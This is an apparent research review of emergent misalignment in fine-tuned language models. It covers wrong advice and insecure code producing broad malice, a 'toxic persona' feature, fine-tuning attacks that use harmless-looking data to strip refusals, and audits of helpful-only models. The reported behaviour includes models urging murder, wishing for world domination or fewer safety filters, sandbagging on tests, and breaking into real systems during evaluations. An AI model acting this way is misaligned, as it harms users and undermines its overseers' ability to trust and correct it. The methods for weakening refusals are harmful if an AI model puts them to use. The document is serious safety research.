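Models trained on insecure code often answer unrelated questions with more code, which makes it awkward to study malice this way. Wang and colleagues used ordinary advice instead. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight domains, including health, law, car maintenance and math. For each question, it also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested them with the 44 prompts described earlier.

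Only the wrong answers caused broad misalignment. They caused similar amounts across domains, and more than insecure code did. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, but part of that gap may come from the scoring, because models trained on obviously wrong answers gave more absurd or satirical replies, which the judge counted as incoherent instead of misaligned.

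Wrong math answers are a surprising cause of misalignment, since a wrong sum rarely hurts anyone. GPT-4o can usually do the math, so perhaps an assistant that keeps getting it wrong looks deliberately unhelpful, and this matters more than the content of the errors. Alternatively, the wrong answers may carry subtle traces of the instruction to write them badly, and the fine-tuned model may learn from those traces. Wang and colleagues addressed this possibility with reinforcement learning. They rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for inaccurate answers it wrote itself, so it had no prewritten answers to imitate. It still became misaligned, and a helpful-only version became more so. In its written reasoning, the trained model sometimes described itself as a character such as "AntiGPT" instead of ChatGPT.

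Turner and colleagues found a similar pattern in open-weight models. Versions of Qwen-32B trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of dangerous sports gave misaligned answers to 18 to 39% of open-ended questions, and less than 1% of their answers were incoherent. The comparable model trained on insecure code had given misaligned answers 6% of the time and incoherent ones a third of the time. Ninety percent of the sports version's misaligned answers were not about sports.

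How surprising this is depends on how different one considers the subjects to be. The reader who commented on the jailbroken model argued that bad medical advice is close to bad relationship advice, and that the much weaker effect of insecure code shows that misalignment does not easily spread to a truly different kind of task. Turner and colleagues replied that going from recommending the wrong vitamin to suggesting that someone murder their husband is a large jump, even if both are advice. The objection weakens the claim that any narrow fault makes a model generally evil, but it matters less to someone deciding whether to deploy the model, because they would not want it to recommend murder in either case.

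In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *Emergent Misalignment and the Anthropic Dispute* argues that training models for these purposes could make them misaligned more generally, and reports a small experiment. An abliterated Qwen model wrote three sets of 3,000 conversations in which an assistant gave bad advice. Two sets encouraged people to neglect privacy, one mildly and one strongly, and the third encouraged rash independent action. A 6.9-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 0.25% of the time both before training and after training on the mild privacy set, 11.25% after the strong privacy set, and 0% after the set on independent action.

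The experiment supports the argument only weakly. Telling a user to skip two-factor authentication is bad advice of the kind Wang and colleagues tested, and has little to do with operating a surveillance system for a government. None of the data involved weapons. The post describes no matched set of good privacy advice, so the 11.25% could partly reflect fine-tuning on privacy advice in general, although the result for the mild set makes this less likely. The difference between the two privacy sets does suggest that how bad the advice is can matter a lot.

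Other experiments disagree about how the harmfulness of the training answers affects misalignment. Turner and colleagues found significantly more misalignment when they made the medical advice worse, for example by replacing a recommendation to take an unsuitable supplement with one to eat a rusty nail. But Drake and Eberstadt had four training sets rated for harmfulness from 0 to 100, and the ratings did not predict how often the trained models gave misaligned answers. Bad medical advice (rated 48) caused misaligned answers 21.7% of the time, risky financial advice (53) 13.9%, and dangerous sports advice (66) only 6.4%. Insecure code (38) caused almost none with the technique they used for this comparison. They trained each model only once, so the exact order might change with more runs, but the gap between medical and sports advice is large.

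### The toxic persona feature

Wang and colleagues examined GPT-4o's activations to see what training on wrong answers had changed. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that broke the activations into 2.1 million features, only a few of which were active at once. They selected 1,000 features whose activity had increased after the training, added each one to the original GPT-4o's activations, and kept the 10 that produced the most misalignment.

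The strongest of the 10 features, named the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on pretraining passages that quoted morally questionable characters and on jailbreak prompts that told the model to play a role. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comic-book villain, and subtracting it from misaligned models reduced their misalignment. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary of the same work, reports that subtraction almost eliminated misalignment in the insecure-code model but not in the one trained on bad legal information. It also notes that adding a feature strongly enough to cause misalignment can make answers incoherent or cut them short.

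The change in this feature's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. This was partly expected, because Wang and colleagues chose the candidate features for being more active in misaligned models. More impressively, the feature's activity rose before the misalignment score did. The activity rose when only 5% of the training answers were bad, but the score stayed at zero until about 25% were bad for health advice and 75% for code.

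These results fit the hypothesis that training on harmful answers can strengthen a persona the model has already learned. A villain is more likely than a conscientious assistant to give bad advice about cars, so strengthening a villain persona helps the model reproduce the training answers and also makes the villain's other behaviors more likely.

But there is probably more than one such persona. Several of the other features involved sarcasm, and they had different effects. Strengthening the toxic persona made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not increase its factual errors, while strengthening a satire feature did. Models trained on insecure code talked more about control, and models trained on wrong advice gave more advice that could hurt the user. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports the same variety in eight open-weight models and 13 training sets. Models with nearly the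 same overall misalignment rate differed widely across eight kinds of behavior. For four of those eight, such as dangerous content, a refusal counts as the aligned response, so a higher misalignment score may partly reflect lost refusals instead of new malice.

Li and colleagues reject the persona explanation more broadly. They report that no general misalignment direction transfers between different misaligned models, that the effect depends strongly on the format of the training data, and that it differs fundamentally from a change of persona. In their view, the model generalizes from its training examples to similar prompts, and the label "evil persona" adds nothing to that explanation. Wang and colleagues' steering results are hard to reconcile with the strongest version of this view, because one feature influenced models trained on several different subjects. But the two teams studied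 different models, and a direction may transfer among versions of GPT-4o but not among smaller models.

### What "method-conditional" misalignment means

Drake and Eberstadt describe emergent misalignment as "method-conditional." By "method" they mean the technique for updating a model's weights, not the way of removing refusals. They compared full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, with LoRA, a cheaper technique that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, LoRA replaces it with

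W' = W + BA

where B has only r columns and A only r rows. The number r is called the rank. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, full fine-tuning can adjust 25 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 1 adjusts 10,000.

Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on Betley and colleagues' insecure code with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. The LoRA version gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time and the fully fine-tuned version 0.3%, which was no more than after training on secure code. Among LoRA versions, misalignment fell as the rank rose, from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank addition is too small to learn a specialized habit of writing insecure code, so training instead strengthens a malicious persona that already makes such code more likely. In their explanation, full fine-tuning has room to learn the specialized habit itself.

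Full fine-tuning can also cause misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt used bad medical advice instead of code, full fine-tuning of the same model produced misaligned answers about 22% of the time, compared with 1% after good medical advice. Turner and colleagues got misaligned answers up to 36% of the time by fully fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter Qwen. The dependence on rank is uncertain. It did not appear in Drake and Eberstadt's 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, which gave misaligned answers about 2% of the time or less at every rank. Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, found the most misalignment at an intermediate rank of around 50, not the lowest.

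The study is more useful for deciding between the persona account and the erosion account, which holds that narrow training wears away the effects of safety training. Drake and Eberstadt included models trained on secure code, which Giordani's evidence for erosion lacked, and measured how far each fine-tuned model's activations had moved back toward the base model. With each technique, the insecure-code and secure-code models had moved back by similar proportions, but only the LoRA model trained on insecure code was noticeably misaligned. It was also the only one of the four whose activations had moved toward the malicious persona. Drift toward the base model therefore can't by itself explain the misalignment.

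The design of this comparison slightly favors the persona account, because Drake and Eberstadt estimated the persona direction from misaligned LoRA models and then measured the same models along it. A separate test avoids this problem by adding the direction to a model that had not had the harmful training. The effect was small but specific to the persona direction, which raised misaligned answers to 2.8%, compared with 1.1% for a random direction.

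Results from base models also count against the erosion explanation, because these models have had no safety training to erode. Evans reports that base models became at least as misaligned as chat models after insecure-code training when the team tested both in the same format. Drake and Eberstadt also saw the effect in a base model, though it was weaker than in the chat version (1.8% compared with 3.4%).

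Researchers who know the direction can't necessarily use it to prevent the problem. Deleting the persona direction from a finished model trained on bad medical advice cut misaligned answers from 21% to 10%. But when Drake and Eberstadt pushed a smaller model away from the direction during the same kind of training, misaligned answers rose from 24% to 50% once they removed the push. Deleting a random direction or pushing along one had no such effects. Apparently the training compensated for the push by strengthening the persona further. They also found that the directions for different training sets overlapped only partly. On a scale where 1 means identical, the overlap was 0.27 for code and medical advice and 0.12 or less for the other pairs. Deleting the code direction did nothing for the medical model. These results support Li and colleagues' claim that there is no single general direction,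 but not their rejection of personas.

### Harmful text as an example or as information

The same insecure code had different effects depending on whether the user had asked for it, which suggests that harmful content alone is not enough to make a model malicious. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this without training, by putting harmful answers into the prompt. Emergent misalignment can also arise when a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt.

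Researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice about money or sports and then asked it 64 unrelated questions. In one version, the advice appeared as previous questions and answers for the model to continue. In the other, the same answers appeared as excerpts from documents to consult. The question-and-answer version produced 30 points more misalignment with the financial advice and 31.6 points more with the sports advice. With the documents, less than 1% of answers were misaligned. The gap remained when the researchers removed every test question that touched on money, physical risk, medicine or crime.

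In further tests, misalignment required both harmful content and a cue to treat it as behavior to copy. When told to continue in the style of the documents, the model gave misaligned answers 54% of the time with harmful documents and never with harmless documents of the same length. Question-and-answer formatting also had no effect if the answers were labeled as bad examples.

This gap may be little more than instruction following, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, since a model that copies a reckless adviser will give reckless advice. It appeared in Gemini and Grok 4.1, but not in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or several open-weight models, most of which refused to copy the examples or became incoherent. The experiment is also only indirect evidence about fine-tuning, because a prompt doesn't change a model's weights and fine-tuning always presents its answers as behavior to copy.

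Inoculation prompting is a training technique for reducing emergent misalignment. Developers add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the bad behavior, such as a statement that the assistant is malicious, and leave it out after training. Because the instruction accounts for the bad answers, training is less likely to change the model's general character. In Drake and Eberstadt's LoRA experiment, this lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 4.75% to zero. However, *Conditional misalignment* shows that a model can score well on standard questions and still be misaligned in other contexts. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with such an instruction became misaligned again under various system prompts, most of which mentioned neither malice nor insecure code. The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

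### Reversing the misalignment

Emergent misalignment seems easy to undo, at least on the usual test questions. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then on secure code. After about 120 secure examples, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, all from a single ambiguous case, and they report that 200 examples fully suppressed the misalignment. Training on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned.

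The repair was less complete than these figures suggest. On a wider set of questions, every kind of misaligned behavior became less common, but some were still above their original level when the extra training ended. The model retrained on health advice also still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Health advice may have suppressed the general misalignment without removing the tendency to write insecure code that first caused it. A fair test of the repair would use programming prompts as well as neutral questions, since any remaining misalignment would be most likely to appear on the programming prompts.

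## Training experiments with data that looks harmless

Fine-tuning on harmless data can repair a misaligned model, as secure code and correct health advice did for GPT-4o. But a chat model that refuses harmful requests sometimes starts to comply with them after fine-tuning on ordinary questions and answers. Developers can cause this by accident, and attackers can cause it deliberately by choosing the harmless-looking examples that weaken refusal most.

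### From accident to attack

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, described developers who fine-tune a model to teach high school students and trust its original safety training to survive. To see how much refusal such a model might lose, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of ordinary instructions with answers. GPT-4 then rated the models' answers to 330 harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful. The table gives the percentage of answers rated 5 before and after fine-tuning, and includes fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples for comparison.

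| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5 / 31.8 | 0.3 / 16.1 |
| Dolly | 4.5 / 23.9 | 0.6 / 12.1 |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8 / 91.8 | 0.3 / 80.0 |

The starting rates differ because the experiments used different system prompts. Training on ordinary data reduced refusals much less than training on harmful examples, but GPT-3.5 Turbo still went from fully helping with about one in 18 harmful requests to nearly one in three. Refusal weakened most consistently for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning, so a developer who tested only requests about violence could miss much of the loss.

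Qi and colleagues suggest that a model may lose some of its safety training as its weights change, or that training only for helpfulness may upset a balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. Adding refusals of harmful requests to the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 31.8% to about 20%, still well above its rate before fine-tuning.

They also warned that attackers might search ordinary datasets for the most damaging examples. He, Xia and Henderson (2024) did this in *What is in Your Safe Data?*. They ranked the examples in Alpaca and Dolly by their similarity to known harmful examples, as measured inside Llama-2-7B, and fine-tuned the model on 100 of the highest-ranked. After training on the selected Alpaca examples, the model gave fully harmful answers to 71.0% of harmful requests, compared with 13.0% after training on 100 random Alpaca examples and 65.8% after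 training on 100 openly harmful examples. For Dolly, the rates were 53.3% with selected examples and 8.2% with random ones.

Those results come from the better of two ranking methods for each dataset. The other method reached 66.5% with Alpaca and 31.8% with Dolly. The 100 Alpaca examples at the bottom of one ranking produced a rate of 3.8%, so the risk from an ordinary dataset depends heavily on which examples a developer uses. Many of the selected examples were lists or math problems. Random math problems also weakened refusal more than random general instructions did, so a developer who trains a model to tutor math may weaken its refusals.

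Both studies used models that are now several generations old, and newer ones may be less fragile. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained three newer models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 100 Alpaca examples selected by the 2024 method. The models' answers averaged only 1.04 to 1.59 on a 1-to-5 harmfulness scale, compared with 4.0 for Llama-2 in the original study. The judges and training settings differed, so the comparison is rough.

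### When learning to answer weakens refusal elsewhere

The main idea of *Safety Offset Learning* is that fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusal when it trains a model to answer harmless requests it would have refused before. Fine-tuning on harmful completions teaches the same shift from refusing to answering, but on harmful requests. Safety therefore depends on whether a shift learned on harmless requests spreads to harmful ones.

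Wang, Hu and colleagues found that it spread only when the original model refused many of the training requests and the model had no easy way to fit the new answers without changing how it refused in general. If some superficial feature reliably sets the training requests apart, the model can learn to disregard that feature instead. The table compares three of the nine training sets they tried on Llama-3.1-8B.

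| Training requests the original model refused | Superficial shortcut available | Harmful requests not refused after training |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | Yes | 5% |
| 33% | No | 11% |
| 91% | No | 69% |

Across all nine sets, the original refusal rate barely correlated with the outcome (0.10), because a shortcut could cancel the effect of even a very high rate. The researchers trained only one model per set, so small differences between sets could easily be chance, but the gap between 5% and 69% is probably too large to be.

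A second experiment used identical answers, included measures meant to rule out shortcuts, and varied only how often the original model refused the requests. As that rate rose from 6% to 18%, 49% and 88%, the average harmfulness of the trained models' answers to harmful requests rose from 1.07 to 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03. These results again come from one run per set.

The two conditions might explain why Isaac and Gervais's security training generalized so little. Their models had refused only 17% of the security test tasks, and the training examples all concerned one kind of authorized work, so the models could have learned a narrow rule about that work.

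But the conditions don't explain why general harmless examples weakened the same models' refusal more, since a chat model has little reason to refuse such examples. The 2024 selection results are hard to explain for the same reason. Llama-3.1-8B refused only 2% of the selected Alpaca examples before training on them. Unless Llama-2 refused many more, a shift from refusing to answering can't explain most of Llama-2's loss of refusal. Forgetting, or some other general effect of fine-tuning, probably contributes too.

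Training on data that met both conditions raised the three newer models' average harmfulness scores on one standard set of harmful requests to between 2.08 and 2.82. The scores stayed between 1.00 and 1.13 with ordinary Alpaca data and rose to between 4.59 and 4.74 with openly harmful data. An automated content screen flagged none of the harmless-looking examples that did the damage.

Refusal fell further than these scores suggest. Llama-3.1-8B answered 94% of the requests without any stock refusal phrase, yet its average harmfulness score was only 2.82. Many of its answers must therefore have been between a refusal and full help, which could be because some tendency to refuse remained or because the model had lost skill.

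The study provides little evidence about other side effects. The trained Llama refused 3.5% of 200 ordinary instructions, compared with 3.0% before training, and gave a different response to each one, so it had not collapsed into refusing everything or repeating itself. The researchers did not measure the quality of those responses, so it is unknown whether the model lost capability.

They also trained models on the same requests with refusals as the answers, to try to confirm that the shift toward answering caused the damage. Both models stopped complying with harmful requests, but one refused two thirds of ordinary instructions and the other refused all of them. This control can't show whether the direction of the shift matters, because a model that refuses most ordinary instructions would look safe either way.

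If a company accidentally included a few wrongly refused requests in its training data, they would probably do limited damage in this way. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 1,000 examples failed to refuse 94% of harmful requests when all the examples were of the damaging kind, but at most 15% when half or fewer were.

### Safety that survived ablation but not harmless data

The way developers make a model safe also affects what training on harmless data can undo. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* starts from an ablated Llama 3 8B, which complied with most harmful requests. The researchers fitted probes to detect harmfulness in the model's activations, then trained the model until the probes no longer detected it in the model's answers. They kept updating the probes because a fixed probe could stop detecting harmfulness while the model still gave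 harmful answers.

The trained models were much safer, though they hardly ever refused. One model explained how to cook a dish that was "the bomb" when asked for a tutorial on making a bomb. Others gave placeholder text or became incoherent.

The researchers then fine-tuned these models and the original Llama 3 8B on 400 conversations, varying the share that was harmful. The table gives StrongREJECT scores on 40 harmful requests, where a higher score means the model gave more harmful help. The two probe-trained models differ in how the probes were updated as the model changed.

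| Harmful share of conversations | Original Llama 3 8B | Continuously updated probes | Probes refitted from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| 0% | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| 20% | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| 40% | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| 60% | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 100% | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

Training on only harmless conversations removed the safety of both probe-trained models but hardly affected the original model. When a fifth of the conversations were harmful, the original model lost its safety too, and larger shares made little further difference.

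Oddly, the model trained with continuously updated probes scored higher on StrongREJECT with purely harmless data than with any mixture that included harmful examples. The harmless conversations were longer, so they may have taught the model to write fuller answers, which tend to score higher.

The paper suggests, but does not test, that probe training changed the ablated model only slightly and that further fine-tuning overrode this change. If so, training on the harmless data brought back the behavior of the ablated model, which had already lost its refusals, rather than weakening refusals of the usual kind. The ablated model had scored 0.76 on the same requests under a slightly different version of the judge. Halloran's ablated models, by contrast, regained refusals after training on ordinary instructions. It is unclear why the results differ, though Halloran used far more data.

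A model's resistance to one method of removing refusals is poor evidence that it will resist another. Ablation raised the original Llama's score from 0.09 to 0.76, but raised the score of the model trained with continuously updated probes only from 0.13 to 0.17. A developer who tested only ablation would have thought the probe-trained model much more robust, even though the original resisted harmless fine-tuning better.

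### Less secure code after training on online comments

Harmless-looking data can also damage behavior unrelated to refusal. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on two sets of online comments, one toxic and one benign. The sets had similar amounts of text, and neither contained code. The researchers then asked the models to solve short Python problems and ran automated checkers on the solutions.

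Training on benign comments raised the rate of security flaws in the models' code by 16% relative to the original models, and toxic comments raised it by 34%. The code worked as well as before, or better. Llama deteriorated more than Qwen, which had specialized training in code, and longer fine-tuning made the problem worse in both.

A test of whether the programs ran correctly would have missed this change, just as tests of general knowledge missed the ablated models' weaker performance on TruthfulQA. But 34% is a relative increase, so it may amount to only a few percentage points. One of the two checkers also looks for general coding mistakes. Wu and colleagues disabled several warnings unrelated to security, but some of the remaining "vulnerabilities" may still be ordinary coding mistakes.

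They call the effect misalignment, which is a stretch if the word implies bad intent. People who write hasty comments online may also write hasty code, so a model trained to imitate their comments could start writing hasty code too. The larger effect of toxic comments suggests misalignment more strongly. Betley and colleagues found that training on insecure code could make a model hostile. This study found that the reverse also happens, as one would expect if hostile text and insecure code belonged to the same persona. It did not measure refusals or ask neutral questions, though, so it can't show whether the models had become hostile in other ways.

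### Whether these models would also become malicious

None of these studies reports how its altered models answered the open-ended questions that researchers use to detect emergent misalignment. The claim that attacks using harmless-looking data cause little emergent misalignment is therefore still a prediction.

The main argument for the prediction is that the data contains no malicious assistant for the model to imitate. With the invented numbers used earlier for flawed code, a malicious assistant would give a sound answer 50% of the time, and an obedient assistant would do so 99% of the time. Each sound answer then multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious rather than obedient by 0.50 / 0.99, or about 0.51, and ten sound answers cut those odds more than 900-fold. On the persona account, good answers to harmless questions should therefore make a malicious character less likely,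 even while they teach the model to refuse less.

Earlier experiments also indirectly support the prediction. GPT-4o did not become broadly misaligned after training on correct advice or secure code, although that data was not meant to weaken refusal. GPT-4o jailbroken by fine-tuning on openly harmful requests showed almost no misalignment on the main questions, and harmless requests should have a smaller effect.

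Weight changes inside a model also provide some weak support. Wang, Hu and colleagues compared the changes early in training and found that those from their harmless-looking but damaging data overlapped by 0.62 with those from the same data in its ordinary form, but by only 0.14 and 0.30 with those from two harmful datasets. The paper emphasizes a small subset of weights on which the damaging data resembled the harmful datasets more than the ordinary data did, but the differences were small (0.13 for the damaging data and 0.04 for the ordinary data with one harmful dataset, and 0.23 and 0.20 with the other).

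The main reason for doubt is the erosion account, under which fine-tuning that weakens refusal could also weaken other good behavior, whatever the examples contain. The code-security result shows that training on text with no bad code can make a model's code worse, so at least one good behavior can be weakened this way. Training data may also carry traits that a human reviewer can't see. *Safety Offset Learning* cites a 2025 study in which models passed on behavioral traits through training data that seemed unrelated to those traits.

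In some harmless-looking data, the assistant has a distinctive character, though not a malicious one. In another experiment, Qi and colleagues used ten innocuous examples to teach models to see themselves as completely obedient. GPT-3.5 Turbo then gave fully harmful answers to up to 87.3% of harmful requests, though the same data barely affected the newer models in the 2026 study. In the informal experiments on answer style, models trained on harmful requests became more misaligned when the assistant in the training data sounded obedient or enthusiastic. If obedience has that effect even without harmful requests, this kind of data could make a model malicious as well as compliant, while data that merely consists of good answers would not.

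## Audits and retraining of helpful-only models

Laboratories also build fully obedient models to find out what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 was well below the skill needed to run an influence operation by itself. The fully trained version refused the influence-operation tasks.

Evaluators can trust such a result only if helpful-only training removed the refusals and little else. They would underestimate the danger if the model had become less skilled or deliberately underperformed. A malicious model could also do harm during the test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models that broke into three organizations' real systems during tests that Anthropic believed had no internet access. Those models had their usual safety training,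 and the most recent one stopped when it identified its target as real. Helpful-only training might remove that kind of restraint.

Leaving out safety training and reversing it in a finished HHH model (one trained to be helpful, honest and harmless) are more alike in practice than they sound. Leaving it out seems cleaner because it doesn't require training the model on examples of an assistant doing harm.

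### Leaving safety training out

The helpful-only GPT-4o that Wang and colleagues studied is the best-documented example of this route. OpenAI filtered refusals out of the model's training data, but also rewarded it for answering questions that broke OpenAI's content rules, including requests for cruel insults and for instructions on self-harm and other dangerous or illegal activities. The model therefore practiced writing harmful answers, much as a model does when a developer reverses its safety training.

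This helps explain the model's misalignment score of 7%. The score came from a few kinds of reply, such as suicide recommendations and insults, that are close to what OpenAI had rewarded. The model seems to have learned to produce certain kinds of harmful content even for users who hadn't asked for it. That is a narrower problem than a general tendency to cause harm, but it is no less dangerous to a user in distress. OpenAI had been using the model for internal evaluations, and Wang and colleagues describe the suicide recommendations as previously unknown.

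The score also depends on OpenAI's definition of misalignment, which excludes a stated desire for more power as long as the answer is neither malicious nor illegal. Other helpful-only models have expressed similar desires, so a broader definition might have given GPT-4o a higher score.

Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the helpful-only GPT-4o on the same wrong advice and insecure code that had made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned. The two versions became misaligned to a similar degree and in nearly the same ways. This is a problem for the erosion account, because OpenAI had never trained the helpful-only model to refuse. Losing refusal training is therefore unlikely to cause emergent misalignment. But the model had still learned to be an assistant, and the rest of its training data may have taught it honesty or concern for users. Losing such behavior could still contribute.

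The helpful-only o3-mini, by contrast, became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained version after reinforcement learning on similar errors. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model's initial behavior matters more when it learns from its own answers than when it imitates supplied text. Suppose the grader rewards every wrong answer, and 10 of every 100 wrong answers from the helpful-only model are openly malicious, compared with 1 of every 100 from the safety-trained model. Training would then reinforce ten times as many malicious answers in the helpful-only model, even though the grader checks only for errors. A helpful-only model could therefore be a risky starting point for further reinforcement learning, even if its misalignment score is low beforehand.

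### An audit of five models

Sosis, Roger and Khursheed (2026), in *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, tested a wider range of behavior in five existing models. Four were helpful-only versions of Qwen3-32B (called Jinx) and of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The fifth was an ablated version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which is helpful-only in effect.

The table shows the problems for which the study singles out each model. A dash means that the study does not single out the model for that problem, though the problem may still have occurred.

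| Model | Misaligned answers | Refusals of harmful requests | Regret after complying | Support for users' delusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jinx | Often severe | – | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Much rarer than in Jinx | – | – | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | Often | Yes | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | Sometimes | – | Yes |
| Ablated Qwen3.5 | Some | – | – | Yes |

Jinx was the most obviously misaligned. Its answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions suggested dangerous or criminal actions, expressed a wish for world domination and occasionally cited imaginary instructions to "ignore human laws and values." Sonnet 4's misaligned answers mostly expressed a wish for fewer restrictions or safety filters so that it could help users better. Sosis and colleagues consider this a natural result of training against refusals, but think it could be very dangerous in a highly capable model.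 Many of these answers would probably not count as misaligned under OpenAI's definition, so Sonnet 4's rate is not comparable with GPT-4o's 7%.

Sonnet 4.5 is not among the misaligned models, but it still refused many harmful requests. Its training may have done little damage because it left many refusals in place. Opus 4.5 is better evidence that a model can lose most of its refusals without becoming broadly misaligned, although it also refused some requests. Laboratories have not published how they trained most of these models, so the audit can't identify what made Jinx so much worse.

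Jinx and Sonnet 4.5 often disowned a harmful answer when the user asked about it later. A commenter on the post took this as a sign that refusal is a superficial habit. A co-author replied that compliance was the superficial habit in these models, since they returned to an HHH model's values when pressed. The two agreed that a model's sense of ethics may be deeper than its decision to refuse. This fits earlier evidence that fine-tuned models still recognize harm in requests they accept. But chat models also tend to apologize when a user questions an answer, so some of these disavowals may be ordinary politeness.

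Most of the models helped with harmful requests even when a system prompt told them to refuse, although they could follow other system prompts. They seem to have lost the ability to refuse on command, which matters to a researcher who wants to turn refusals on for part of an experiment. Many of them also agreed with users who described delusions, perhaps because training a model never to turn down a request can also teach it not to question a claim.

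Sosis and colleagues also tested for sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. They gave each model simple arithmetic problems and information suggesting that a high score would interfere with a goal in its system prompt. The helpful-only Opus 4.5 sandbagged much more often than the HHH version, and in its written reasoning it openly put the goal ahead of accuracy. The HHH version often dismissed the scenario as a test, so the gap may partly reflect how readily each version recognized or mentioned the test rather than how willing it was to underperform. The other helpful-only models sandbagged about as often as their HHH counterparts, or less.

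The ablated Qwen is important because few researchers have asked an ablated model open-ended questions that can reveal malice. It gave some misaligned answers to those questions and in other tests, including one based on *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of how models behave when they can harm the organization they work for. If ablation only interrupts refusal, it should have added almost no such answers. But Sosis and colleagues do not report how often the original Qwen3.5 gave misaligned answers, so they may have been just as common before ablation. They also had no copy with an unrelated direction deleted. The result is a reason to run a controlled test, but it doesn't show that ablation causes misalignment.

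### Political slant behind the refusals

The study does compare the ablated Qwen with the original on one kind of behavior, which is how they respond to questions that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. Qwen models have learned not to answer these questions. In the discussion below the post, an author gave the percentage of them that each model either refused or answered with a slant toward the party's view, and the percentage that it answered with that slant. The difference is the percentage it refused.

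| Version of Qwen3.5 | Refused | Slanted answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with reasoning | 21.0 | 72.5 | 6.5 |
| Ablated, with reasoning | 0 | 96.5 | 3.5 |
| Original, without reasoning | 20.0 | 79.5 | 0.5 |
| Ablated, without reasoning | 0 | 91.5 | 8.5 |

When the models reasoned before answering, ablation removed the refusals, but slanted answers replaced them, and the total share of censored responses rose slightly, from 93.5% to 96.5%. Ablation exposed another trained behavior that the refusals had partly hidden. A researcher who counted only refusals would wrongly conclude that the models now discussed these subjects freely.

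The figures don't suggest that ablation made the model more partisan. Of the questions it answered, the original model slanted about 92% with reasoning and 99% without. The ablated model slanted 96.5% and 91.5%, so the rate rose with reasoning and fell without it. This is what one would expect if refusal and political slant are mostly separate inside the model, as Frank's larger sample suggested for the safety and political directions in Yi-1.5-9B.

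With reasoning, Jinx gave censored responses to 55.0% of the questions, and nearly all of these responses were slanted. The author gave no figure for the original Qwen3-32B, so it is unclear whether Jinx's training reduced the slant. The three helpful-only Claude models gave censored responses to between 0% and 6.7% of the questions, which suggests that the slant comes from Qwen's original training and not from removing refusals.

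### Training models to stop refusing

An audit of other people's models can't show which part of their training caused a problem. Sosis and colleagues therefore made helpful-only models themselves, starting from Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. They used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make them comply with harmful requests, and included math problems to preserve the models' skills. This method, which they call anti-refusal training, combines the two variants of harmful-completion fine-tuning.

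The trained models had many of the faults found in the audit. They showed some misalignment, which generally increased as training continued. Haiku's misalignment was subtle. It often expressed a wish for greater capabilities and only occasionally gave a highly inappropriate answer without being asked for one. The models also very often expressed regret about harmful answers, flattered or agreed with users too readily, and were hard to steer.

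The training also made both Qwen models less censored, even on questions asked in Chinese, although all the training data was in English and none of it was meant to counter censorship. Ablation had removed Qwen3.5's political refusals but left its slant, so training on compliant answers seems to change more than deleting a refusal direction does. This broader effect is useful here, but it could also explain why the training causes misalignment.

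As a control, Sosis and colleagues repeated the supervised stage with the same amount of harmless data in place of the harmful examples. The resulting models complied with few harmful requests and did not show "egregious emergent misalignment." This suggests that the harmful examples caused the main effects. But Haiku's misalignment after anti-refusal training was mostly subtle, so the absence of egregious misalignment is weak evidence for that model. The control also left out reinforcement learning, which may have caused some of the misalignment in the anti-refusal models.

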